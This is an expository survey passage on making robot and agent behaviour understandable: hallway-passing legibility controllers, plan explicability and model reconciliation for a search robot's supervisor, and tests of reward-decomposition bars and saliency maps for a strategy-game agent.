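The researchers built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. Participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. The robot always travelled in the opposite direction, so participants met it head-on every time they crossed. In the first study, 45 people each did five trials, one with each of five controllers (the programs that steer the robot), in a balanced order.

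All five controllers plan in the same way. Twenty times a second, the program samples 250 possible movements for the next three seconds, assumes that the person will keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, and scores each movement for progress and safety. Four of the controllers add a bonus for making the robot's intent clear. Three of those calculate the bonus from a guess about what the pedestrian believes, much like the guess about an observer in the bottle experiments:

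P(intent | path) = exp(−C(path, intent) / λ) / Σ exp(−C(path, other) / λ)

C is the cost of pursuing an intent along the path so far, and the sum runs over all possible intents. λ represents the pedestrian's inattention. Suppose the robot's path has a cost of 1 if the robot intends to pass on the left and 2 if it intends to pass on the right. With λ at 0.2, the pedestrian is 99% sure the robot will pass on the left. With λ at 1 they are 73% sure, and with λ at 5 only 55%. As λ increases, the pedestrian's belief approaches an even split among the intents, as if they had noticed nothing. But λ is part of the robot's model of the person, and Goyal and colleagues left testing different values to future work.

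The controllers differ in what they treat as the robot's intent:

- Goal-based legibility signals which end of the hallway the robot is heading for. The efficient path to one end already rules out the other, so the most legible path is also the most predictable one.
- Fixed passing-side legibility sets up imaginary targets to the left and right of the hallway's end. The program picks a side at random and keeps to it whatever the person does.
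- Adaptive passing-side legibility uses the same targets, but estimates from the person's path which side they are likely to take and steers for the other.
- Social momentum treats the robot and the person as a rotating pair. Seen from above, the line between them swings clockwise if each passes with the other on their right, and anticlockwise if the other is on their left. The program calculates the pair's angular momentum, a physical measure of rotation, and favours movements that add to whichever rotation has begun.
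- The controller with no legibility only makes progress and avoids collisions.

### Smoother walking, but no clearer answer

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The last two columns of the table come from a later analysis of the recorded paths.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
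|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | 23% |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | 19% |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | 14% |
| Goal-based | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | 9% |

People rated the two adaptive methods significantly more competent than the other three. Goal-based legibility scored lowest, but not significantly lower than the other two, one of which was no legibility at all. People also found it more mentally and physically demanding than the adaptive methods. One participant complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving".

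The researchers also measured people's average acceleration, since someone who keeps speeding up and slowing down is probably having trouble with the robot. Acceleration was significantly lower with all three passing-side methods, including social momentum, than with either goal-based legibility or no legibility. How much people turned did not differ significantly.

Only one question was directly about legibility. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", and their ratings didn't differ significantly between controllers. This is only weak evidence that the legible motion wasn't legible, because the statement is about the robot's destination, which was hardly in doubt in a hallway with two ends. Nobody asked participants which side they thought the robot would take, so there is no direct evidence that they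 could tell.

Goyal and colleagues then looked for indirect evidence in the paths. At each moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. The conflict-resolution time is how long before their actual closest point this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. At participants' average walking speed, the robot and the person approached each other at about 1.4 metres a second, so a conflict-resolution time of 1.63 seconds corresponds to 2.3 metres of approach, and one of 0.28 seconds to 0.4 metres.

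The researchers interpret a longer conflict-resolution time as a sign that people worked out the robot's passing side sooner, but it could also mean that the robot got out of the way sooner. If a blindfolded person walked straight ahead and the robot swerved early, the time would be long even though the person had understood nothing. The robot did the largest share of the avoiding with social momentum and the smallest with goal-based legibility, which rewards the robot for heading straight for its end of the hallway. The study is good evidence that the passing-side methods make encounters smoother, but much weaker evidence that they do so by helping people understand the robot.

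The setting was also undemanding. The participants were 22 years old on average, came from a university and were fairly familiar with robotics. They met one robot at a time, repeatedly, and it moved at 0.33 metres a second, less than a third of their walking speed.

### The habit of keeping to one side

Following the local custom about which side to pass on did not go with better results in the experiment. There was such a custom, and the robot and the person passed on the usual side in 69% of encounters. This share was 81% with goal-based legibility and 76% with no legibility, the two controllers that left the choice of side to the person. It was only 51% with the fixed passing-side method, which chose the side at random, yet people walked more smoothly with that method.

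That comparison separates the effect of signalling from the effect of following custom, but not from the effect of accommodating the person. People rated the robot that signalled a randomly chosen side no more competent than the one that signalled nothing. Ratings improved only when the robot also adapted to the person, and every controller that chose its side to suit the person also signalled it. The higher ratings may therefore be a response to the robot giving way.

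In *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), 42 employees of Woven by Toyota, the company developing the delivery robot, walked past it in a mock-up of an apartment hallway. The robot always passed on the left, as is customary in Japan. In three versions, it was on the left from the start and either kept its speed, slowed down or stopped when it came near the person. In the fourth, it drove down the middle and moved left when the person was eight metres away. People rated the fourth version 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly higher than each of the others, but they didn't walk any more efficiently.

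Custom can't explain that result. Several participants said they felt safer when they could see that the robot had noticed them. However, the fourth version also ended up 20 centimetres closer to the wall, which left people more room. The fourth version had no clear advantage at blind corners, where the robot couldn't react from far away.

Breaking a custom can still do more harm than leaving out a signal. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues had 166 people rank four videos of a four-legged robot passing someone in a hallway. In one, the robot kept right, walked slowly and pointed its arm where it was going. Each of the others left out one of these behaviours. The robot that didn't keep right came last, and people found it less safe than even the one that walked at 1.3 metres a second instead of 0.5. But they had just watched a video of people keeping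 right, so they may have noticed the custom more than they would in a real hallway.

### Walking while distracted

In their second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people and distracted them. Participants listened to a passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked back and forth with their stickers. The robot used social momentum, the adaptive passing-side method or no legibility method. The researchers compared the results with those of the undistracted people in the first study.

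With the distraction, people rated the mental demand at 8.58 on a 21-point scale, compared with 4.14 without it, and walked at 0.96 metres a second instead of 1.11. Still, 91% answered every question correctly, so the distraction wasn't overwhelming. The researchers suspect that the slow robot left people free to concentrate on the phone.

Distracted people did not rate the three controllers significantly differently on any measure, but they accelerated less with social momentum than with the no-legibility controller. They also accelerated less with the adaptive passing-side method, though that difference was not significant. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. In an exploratory analysis, the advantage of social momentum was larger among faster walkers, but the overall test for that pattern was not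 significant.

Conflict-resolution times were in the same order: 2.35 seconds for social momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive passing-side method and 0.81 for no legibility. All three are longer than the times for attentive people, but distraction should have shortened them if the measure captured how soon people read the robot's intent. Slower walking explains some of the difference, but at the average speeds, 2.35 seconds is still about 3 metres of approach, compared with 2.3 metres in the first study. The comparison is rough because the groups consisted of different people, but it's another reason to doubt that the measure reflects understanding.

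Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may respond to the robot's movement out of the corner of their eye, without forming an opinion about it. That would explain why people's walking differed between controllers but their ratings did not. The results would also make sense if the robot made more room for people under one controller than under another.

### Body motion, lights, text and sound

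A robot could also announce what it is about to do. Cohen and colleagues compared ways for a four-legged robot to signal its next action. Each person watched ten clips, from a set of 78, of the robot at a crosswalk, making a turn, passing someone or starting to move. They chose its next action from six options and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Text worked best, closely followed by speech, and body motion worked worst. Lights were in between, with 58% correct answers. Without a signal, people got 14% right, about what they would get by guessing.

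The task was easy with text and speech, because a display reading "TURNING LEFT" nearly matches the answer "Turn Left". Adding a second, matching signal to text, speech or lights didn't make people more accurate.

People who saw no signal were nearly always wrong, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7 on average. Those who saw body motion were right three times as often but slightly less confident, at 4.2. So people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a robot. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals.

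People can find a robot's signals harder to understand in person than in a video. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, showed a wheeled robot to 97 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. The robot communicated either through a strip of coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot riding on top, which looked, pointed and spoke. On average, people understood 65% of the messages online and 35% in the museum, and the drop was largest for the lights. Across both settings, 77% of responses correctly identified an upcoming turn when the humanoid signalled it, and 33% when the lights did. The percentages in the study by Cohen and colleagues would therefore probably be lower on a real pavement, though speech may well still work better than lights there.

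Unlike the museum visitors, who mostly watched, a pedestrian has to understand a robot's signal in time to act on it. Hart and colleagues tested this in a mock hallway with a robot that always moved to its left, against the local habit of keeping right. It signalled at a distance of 4 metres and turned at 2.75, too late for most people to respond to the turn. All 11 people who saw a blinking turn signal came within a metre of the robot, which counted as a conflict. So did eight of the 16 who saw an animated head on a screen turn to the left. The sample is small, but the turn signal clearly didn't help. In earlier work by the same group, people understood the lights after seeing the robot use them once.

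None of these studies compared announcing a passing side, by text or speech, with moving to that side in the same hallway, so it is unknown whether a robot that announced its side would do better than one that moved over early.

### Sharing the controls

The joystick-steered arm that Liu and colleagues studied is an example of *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a program control a robot together. Here too, the observer also acts. The legibility formula for bottles scores a whole path, which is no use when the person may change direction at any moment, so the researchers score each small movement instead:

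legibility = log P(movement | guessed object) − log P(movement | most similar alternative)

Each probability is the chance that a person heading for that object would make that movement. A score near zero means the movement would suit either object.

The program also adjusts how much the joystick counts. In the simulation, the person's input started at 60% of the combined movement and could fall to 20% as the program became more confident and the arm got closer to the object. For example, the person's share was 40% when the arm was close to the object and the program was 80% confident. If the person let go of the joystick, the program took over completely.

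People in the simulation named the object that the program had guessed and also said whether the robot had understood what they wanted. They said yes in 38% of trials with ordinary assistance, compared with 96% and 99% at the two legible settings. People who can't tell whether the robot has understood them have good reason to keep steering, which would explain why legible assistance reduced their effort. There were only two objects to choose from, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with many objects or with several in a line.

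## A search robot whose supervisor has an outdated map

After an earthquake, a robot searches a damaged building while a supervisor outside follows it on a map. Both start with the same blueprint. The robot finds corridors blocked by rubble and gaps where walls have collapsed, and it updates its own copy of the map but not the supervisor's. When it turns away from what looks like the shortest route, the supervisor knows where it is going but can't tell why it is taking that route. Exaggerated motion, as in the bottle experiments, would not help, because it clarifies the robot's goal, which the supervisor already knows.

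Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University have used this setting to study correct plans that look wrong to an observer. Their robots plan with a *model* of the task, which lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, some effects, and conditions that must hold before the robot can take it. The *optimal* plan reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. If the observer's model differs from the robot's, a plan that is optimal in the robot's model can be wasteful in the observer's.

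Suppose the supervisor's map shows two routes to the target room, a corridor with a cost of 5 and stairs with a cost of 9. The robot has found the corridor blocked, so it takes the stairs, and the supervisor sees a plan that costs 4 more than necessary. There are two ways to address this mismatch. In *explicable planning*, the robot chooses a plan that the observer expects, even if it costs more. In *model reconciliation*, the robot keeps its plan and tells the observer enough about the differences between their models to make the plan the best one in the observer's updated model. Here the robot can't follow the plan the supervisor expects, but it can correct the supervisor's map by reporting that rubble blocks the corridor, which makes 9 the lowest cost on that map too.

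### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into definitions. An explanation is a set of corrections to the observer's model, all of them true according to the robot's own model. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is then optimal in the updated model:

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the best plan, both in the observer's updated model

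Sending the supervisor the robot's whole map would always be a complete explanation, but the supervisor could miss the one relevant fact among dozens of others. A *minimal* explanation is the smallest complete one, which in this example is the single correction about the corridor.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the observer learns something else. Suppose the supervisor's map also shows a solid wall between a storeroom and the target room, but the wall has collapsed and rubble behind it still blocks the way. While the supervisor believes the wall is standing, the correction about the corridor is enough to explain why the robot takes the stairs. But if someone later tells them the wall has collapsed without mentioning the rubble, they will think there is a route through the gap that costs 7, and taking the stairs will look wrong again.

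A *monotonic* explanation is one that no further true correction can undo. The smallest such explanation here contains two corrections, one about the rubble in the corridor and one about that behind the storeroom wall. The robot needn't mention the wall itself.

Corrections can also be about what a robot is able to do. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. An observer who doesn't know this will think the tucking wastes time. The minimal explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm.

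Some plans have several minimal explanations. They are equally good under the theory, but *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019) found that people preferred corrections about the effects of actions.

### Searching for the fewest corrections

A program can find a minimal explanation by starting from the observer's model and correcting it, one difference at a time, to match the robot's. After each correction, it works out the best plan in the new model and checks whether the robot's plan is as good. It tries each correction on its own before trying pairs, and all pairs before sets of three, so the first set that works is also the smallest. The two maps differ on the corridor, the storeroom wall and the rubble behind it, which gives 2³ = 8 possible maps, but the search can stop once it has corrected the corridor.

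The search for a monotonic explanation starts instead from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out. The robot can leave out the collapse of the wall. It has to mention the rubble in the corridor, because otherwise the corridor looks open, and the rubble behind the wall, because otherwise someone who knows about the collapse will think the gap is open. Whenever leaving out a set of facts fails, the program can also discard every larger set that includes it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, this cut the number of models to examine from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

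In tests on similar problems, also with ten differences, Chakraborti and colleagues found minimal explanations of two or three corrections and monotonic ones of three to five. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds when there were three differences, but with ten it took from 48 seconds on the easiest problem to nearly two hours on the hardest.

Faster computers are of limited help, because each check requires solving a planning problem and the number of possible models doubles with every difference. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proved that deciding whether a small enough explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than any in NP, the class that contains many well-known scheduling and routing puzzles.

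Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut. The program checks that the robot's plan works, that every action in it serves a purpose, and that either the plan looks better than before or the expected plan now fails. It no longer checks that the robot's plan is the best. On two delivery problems, this cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but the program gave three corrections where a complete explanation needed five.

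### When the corridor is only slower

The robot has a different choice if rubble slows it down without stopping it. Suppose the corridor now has a cost of 11 instead of 5. The robot can follow the route the supervisor expects, at an extra cost of 2, or take the stairs and explain why.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put both options on one scale. The robot looks for the plan and explanation that minimise

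number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the robot's best plan)

provided that the plan is optimal in the observer's updated model. The number α sets how many corrections a unit of extra cost is worth. Taking the stairs scores 1 + α × 0 = 1, and taking the corridor scores 0 + α × 2 = 2α. So the robot conforms if α is below 0.5 and explains if it is above. A low value suits a robot with a poor radio link, and a high one suits a robot with little battery left. If rubble blocks the corridor completely, the robot has to explain whatever the value of α.

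When the robot conforms to the supervisor's expectations, the supervisor's map stays wrong. A supervisor who expects a trip of 5 and times it will notice that it takes 11, but the formula leaves out that surprise. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that explicable behaviour can amount to a white lie, because it reinforces a false belief to make the interaction easier.

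The robot can also compromise by choosing a plan that takes some extra work but needs fewer corrections. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, rubble had blocked the route that the supervisor expected. The robot could clear a different passage, which took extra work but needed one correction, or use an opening that the collapse had created, which took less work but needed three. On the maps that they later showed to people, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, and plans that needed no correction had a cost of 16.

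### Tests with people

In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues tested explicable plans with a real robot that built towers out of blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but looked just like the light ones. The least-effort plan was therefore sometimes roundabout. For example, the robot might leave a heavy block where it was and stack light ones on top of it. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems, the least-effort plan and one chosen to be explicable. They marked each action that seemed to contribute to the tower, then rated how comprehensible the plan was from 1 to 10.

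People saw a purpose in 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% of those in the least-effort plans. The average ratings were 9.65 and 6.92. The differences are large, but the researchers picked problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would be smaller in everyday use. They also didn't test whether telling people which blocks were heavy would have worked as well, without the robot having to do the lifting.

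Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested model reconciliation in an empirical follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw 12 pairs of maps, one accurate and one outdated, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince a teammate that a given route was the best. Twelve people could mark as much as they liked and mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and most produced minimal explanations. So people can find minimal explanations but don't necessarily prefer to give them. The study is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting maps, because the researchers had shown them how.

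In the other study, 27 people played the supervisor. On each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They knew the robot's map might differ from theirs, and they could ask for an explanation. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The explanation was either the full list of differences between the maps, a minimal explanation, or a list that showed only that the route would work. People who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, and they could generally tell when it didn't prove that the route was the best.

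People's decisions about whether to ask for an explanation fit the theory less well. The theory predicts that they won't need one when the route is already the best on their own map, but they asked in about a third of these cases. This is reasonable given the scoring, because if an explanation settles the matter, asking raises the expected score of anyone less than about 93% sure of the answer. It is harder to account for the roughly 40% of cases in which the route was worse than another on their map and they did not ask. Some may have judged it second-best without further thought, while others may not have spotted the better route. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people's reasoning is limited, whereas the theory assumes that the observer can work out the best plan in their own model.

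These percentages are approximate. For the same study, the earlier paper on balancing reports 382 cases that required an explanation, 25 with compromise plans and 40 with explicable plans. These add up to 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324.

Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Trusting it was safe in this study because every route worked and every correction was true. A robot with a faulty map would produce corrections that look just as convincing. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, acknowledge that a robot can explain only in terms of what it believes, and that in a longer dialogue the robot's model may need correcting instead of the human's.

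### "Why not the corridor?"

A complete explanation has to show that the robot's plan beats every alternative, which is often more than the supervisor wants to know. A supervisor who asks "Why not the corridor?" has one alternative in mind. Psychologists call such questions *contrastive* and the rejected alternative the *foil*. For these questions, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that the robot's plan work and beat the foil in the updated model.

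Answering only the supervisor's question about the corridor can shorten the explanation. If the supervisor already knows that the storeroom wall has gone, a complete explanation has to mention the rubble behind it as well as the rubble in the corridor, while an answer about the corridor needs to mention only the rubble there. But the supervisor may then ask about the storeroom, so the explanation stays shorter only if they had no other route in mind.

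Some of the people who played the robot in Chakraborti and colleagues' study also argued against particular alternatives, often by comparing costs. Others left out facts that a teammate could infer from watching. For example, a teammate who has just seen the robot drive through a passage that the map shows as blocked doesn't need to be told that the passage is open.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead starts from the supervisor's question and treats it as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the supervisor asked why the robot didn't use the slow corridor, the robot would plan again with the corridor required, and the supervisor could compare the new plan's cost of 11 with the original plan's cost of 9. If the corridor is blocked, there is no second plan to compare. The robot doesn't have to guess what the supervisor believes, but the supervisor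 has to think of the right question. Comparing only the costs may also leave the supervisor wondering why a corridor marked 5 now costs 11.

### One framework for three properties

Explicability, legibility and predictability came from separate lines of research, which made different assumptions about the observer. Legibility research assumed that the observer considers several goals the robot might have and never doubts that one of them is right. Explicability research usually assumed that the observer has a single model of the robot, which may be wrong. The Bayesian formulation of Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues lets the observer consider several models, plus the hypothesis that none of them is right. Under that hypothesis, the robot behaves at random, so every possible path has the same small probability.

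In the paper's example, a floor manager watches an office robot and thinks it is fetching either coffee or mail for someone in a particular room. The robot is fetching coffee. As it moves, the manager updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, like the observer of the robot arm.

Suppose the manager starts out thinking there is a 45% chance that the robot is fetching coffee, a 45% chance that it is fetching mail and a 10% chance that it is doing neither. A robot moving at random would take any given path 1% of the time. An efficient path has a probability of 20% if the robot is on the errand that the path suits. A path that suits only coffee has a probability of 1% if the robot is fetching mail. A long detour has a probability of 0.01% if the robot is fetching coffee and zero if it is fetching mail.

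| Path so far | Coffee | Mail | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both errands | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| Efficient only for coffee | 94.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Long detour, impossible for mail | 4.3% | 0% | 95.7% |

A path is explicable if "neither" stays improbable to the manager, and legible if the true errand becomes probable. The path that suits both errands is therefore explicable but not legible, while the path that suits only coffee is explicable and legible. Without the "neither" hypothesis, the long detour would make the manager 100% sure that the errand was coffee. The formula for robot arms has the same flaw, which lets it reward a hand for swinging far out to one side. Adding "neither" removes the flaw without a separate cap on exaggeration.

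Predictability here means the probability the manager assigns to the rest of the path, which is slightly different from matching the expectations of someone who knows the goal. The office robot can move only down, left and right, and it never returns to a square, so on some paths it has only one way to continue. The manager can then predict every remaining step without knowing whether the robot is fetching coffee or mail.

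The framework also implies that the same detour looks stranger when the robot had many better paths to choose from. This seems plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test it on people. The paper also covers only single encounters. "Neither" means that the manager no longer believes either explanation, but it does not specify what they believe instead, and that new belief will affect how they interpret the robot the next day.

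*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) deals with observers whose beliefs change during a single run. In its experiment, 60 people monitored a taxi's schedule as it was revealed one passenger at a time. They were supposed to believe at first that traffic was light, and the order of the pick-ups could reveal that it was heavy. A robot that plans for such an observer can sometimes correct a false belief through its actions, and then stop choosing less efficient actions to match that belief.

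### Guessing what the supervisor believes

Most of these methods require the robot to know the observer's model. In the rescue setting this is reasonable at first, because the robot and the supervisor start with the same blueprint. It becomes less reasonable as the supervisor hears from other robots, talks to firefighters or forgets some of what they have read. The robot has only an estimate of the supervisor's model, and as Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati remark, people don't store their models in a planning language.

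One approach is to learn people's reactions without modelling their beliefs. For the tower-building robot, Zhang and colleagues labelled the actions in plans for 23 problems and trained a statistical model to predict the labels for new plans. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) instead predicts people's ratings from how far a plan departs from the plans they expect. A robot can use such a predictor to detect that a route will look odd, but not to identify which fact the supervisor is missing, so the predictor is more useful for choosing explicable plans than for writing explanations.

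Sreedharan and colleagues let the robot consider several possible observer models at once when it generates an explanation. If the robot is unsure about k separate facts, there are 2ᵏ possible models, each with a probability. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it makes the plan optimal. A *conformant* explanation has a robustness of 1, so it works in every possible model.

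Suppose the robot estimates a 30% chance that the supervisor has heard about the collapsed storeroom wall. The correction about the corridor then has a robustness of 0.7. Adding a correction about the rubble behind the wall raises the robustness to 1, but the supervisor probably doesn't need this second correction. The robot could also ask whether they know about the wall and give the second correction only if they do. Asking keeps explanations short, but it takes up the time of someone who may be running the whole rescue.

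Even a conformant explanation covers only the possibilities the robot has listed. If the supervisor wrongly believes the stairs have collapsed, and the robot hasn't considered this, correcting the supervisor's beliefs about corridors won't make its route look sensible. The explanation would also fail with a supervisor who has the right map but can't find the best route on it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting plans that are nearly optimal in the observer's model, which allows for people who plan fairly well but not perfectly.

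### Learned policies

Model reconciliation was designed for robots whose models consist of separate facts that a program can list and compare. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2021), Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh extended it to other problems that can be written in logic. It is harder to apply to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Baier and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that it is relevant to such agents, but that very little work has applied it to them.

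An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 expects the robot at the junction in the opening section to turn right for the reward of 5. If the discount factor is really 0.4, correcting the observer's value makes the left turn optimal in the observer's model too. This works only because the robot follows its Q-values exactly. A trained neural network may have learned a policy that is not optimal for its reward and discount factor, and an observer who knew both would still find some of its actions puzzling. To explain those actions, the robot would have to describe the network's errors, which are not facts about the task.

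Researchers have had an easier time adapting legibility. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, adjust the Q-values of an agent that has already finished training:

legible Q-value = Q-value + α × log P(agent's policy | situation, action)

The probability is the observer's belief, after seeing the action, that the agent is following its actual policy rather than one of several others. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 5.0 but fits three policies equally well, while another has a Q-value of 4.5 and makes the observer 90% sure of the right policy. With α at 1, the adjusted values are 5.0 − 1.10 = 3.90 and 4.5 − 0.11 = 4.39, so the agent takes the second action, which makes its policy clearer to the observer.

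In a small grid with three possible goals, the adjusted agent moved toward whichever wall made its goal unambiguous. But the simulated observer used the same Q-values as the agent, so the agent's estimate of the observer's expectations was correct by design. Persiani and Hellström also assume that a real observer correctly pictures the agent's structure. They concede that this may not hold in general, and suggest a dialogue beforehand to correct the observer's model.

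## A strategy-game agent explained with saliency maps and reward bars

Showing people an agent's Q-values is a simple way to explain which action it chooses, but not why it values that action more. If attacking one fort is worth 90 to the agent and attacking another is worth 70, people can tell which fort it will attack, but not what makes the difference. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of picture that might explain the difference. One splits each Q-value into bars for different types of reward, and the other is the saliency map. Their study was an early controlled test of such explanations, on 124 people with no training in AI.

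The researchers built their own strategy game, which is simpler than StarCraft II. A StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching the game notice different events. In the researchers' game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, with forts, tanks, towns or cities in the four quarters around it. Some belong to the enemy and some to the agent's own side. At each decision the agent has to attack one of them. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when its allies or its own tank do. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when its tank is destroyed. A large fort can bring more points than a small one but does more damage in return, so attacking it may cut the game short.

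### Splitting a Q-value into bars

The bars come from *reward decomposition*. The designers sort the rewards into types that mean something to people, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. The ordinary Q-value is the sum:

Q(action) = Q₁(action) + Q₂(action) + Q₃(action) + …

The agent had six types of reward, for damaging and for destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate small neural network estimated the future reward of each type. After every action in training, the program moved each network's estimate a tenth of the way towards a target. The target was the reward of that type just received, plus 0.9 (the discount factor) times the network's estimate for the agent's next action.

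Here is an invented example with only three types:

| Action | Damaging enemy forts | Destroying enemy forts | Damage to cities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the large fort | +50 | +100 | −80 | 70 |
| Attack the small fort | +30 | +90 | −30 | 90 |

The agent attacks the small fort because that action has the higher total. This attack is predicted to earn 30 points less from enemy forts, but also to lose 50 points less from harm to cities. An observer who saw only the totals might think it was predicted to do more damage to the enemy. Saulières describes a variant that plots only the differences between the two actions' bars, so the observer doesn't have to subtract.

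### Saliency maps made by changing objects

Anderson and colleagues changed one property of one object at a time, instead of blurring or greying out patches of the picture. Their program could remove a tank, turn an ally into an enemy, swap a large object for a small one, swap a city for a fort, or raise and lower an object's health by 30%. After each change it ran the network again and recorded how far a bar had moved.

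Suppose the bar for damage to cities is at −80. If the program turns the allied city into an enemy one and the bar shrinks to −5, the city gets a score of 75 on the friend-or-enemy map. If changing a fort's health only moves the bar to −77, the fort gets a score of 3 on the health map. Higher scores appear in brighter colours. The program ignores the direction of the change, so the map shows how strongly a city affects the bar, but not whether the city raises or lowers it.

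In the tutorial, the researchers told participants that a saliency map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is easy to remember but a little misleading, because the network takes in the whole game map at once, and the colours show what would change its estimate.

### Four groups and fourteen decisions

The participants were students at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers randomly assigned each session of one to six people to one of four conditions. The control group saw the game and the score. The second group also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth also saw both.

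All participants went through the same 14 decisions across four games. At each one they looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation, so the explanations could help with later predictions but not with the current one. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

Researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a little for finer points and deducted a little for some mistakes.

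People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). The published variances imply a large gap, about 23 points out of 100. The researchers then compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, and the bars made a significant difference (p = .012), accounting for about 5% of the variation in scores. The same comparison for saliency maps was only marginally significant (p = .086), and the maps accounted for about 2% of the variation. The two effects may not differ significantly from each other, so these results aren't good evidence that bars work better than maps.

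The scoring also favoured the bars. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who made this point, 36 had seen the bars. Some of them may have learned this from the tutorial rather than from studying the agent's decisions.

### Eight people who found a fault

The agent's reward bars for harming its own side were often strongly negative even when it was attacking an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. The researchers called this "paranoia". Eight people noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward bars. Half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that half is about one in 256. Still, about seven in eight of the people who saw the bars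 did not mention the fault.

It came from the training algorithm, SARSA. During training, the agent takes some actions at random to discover what they lead to. It did this for 90% of its decisions at first and 10% by the end. SARSA learns Q-values for the agent as it behaves in training, so they still include the expected losses from random attacks after training ends and those attacks stop.

Suppose half the objects on a typical map are allies and attacking one costs 100 points. If 10% of decisions are random, the agent will attack an ally by accident in 5% of its decisions, at an average cost of 5 points per decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cost of an endless series of later decisions is

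5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 45 points

An attack that keeps the tank alive therefore carries a 45-point penalty for accidents that will never happen, while one that gets the tank killed does not. The best description in the study came close to this, noting that by the third decision the agent gave a positive value to its own destruction. Another participant wrote that, on a map with four friendly forts, the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen."

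Saliency maps were poorly suited to revealing this fault, because they mark objects on the current game map and the penalties were for accidents on later maps. Although 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen saliency maps, a split at least that favourable to saliency maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

### Predicting the next attack

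Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved with practice. This doesn't prove that people learned nothing, because the maps kept changing and later decisions may have been harder.

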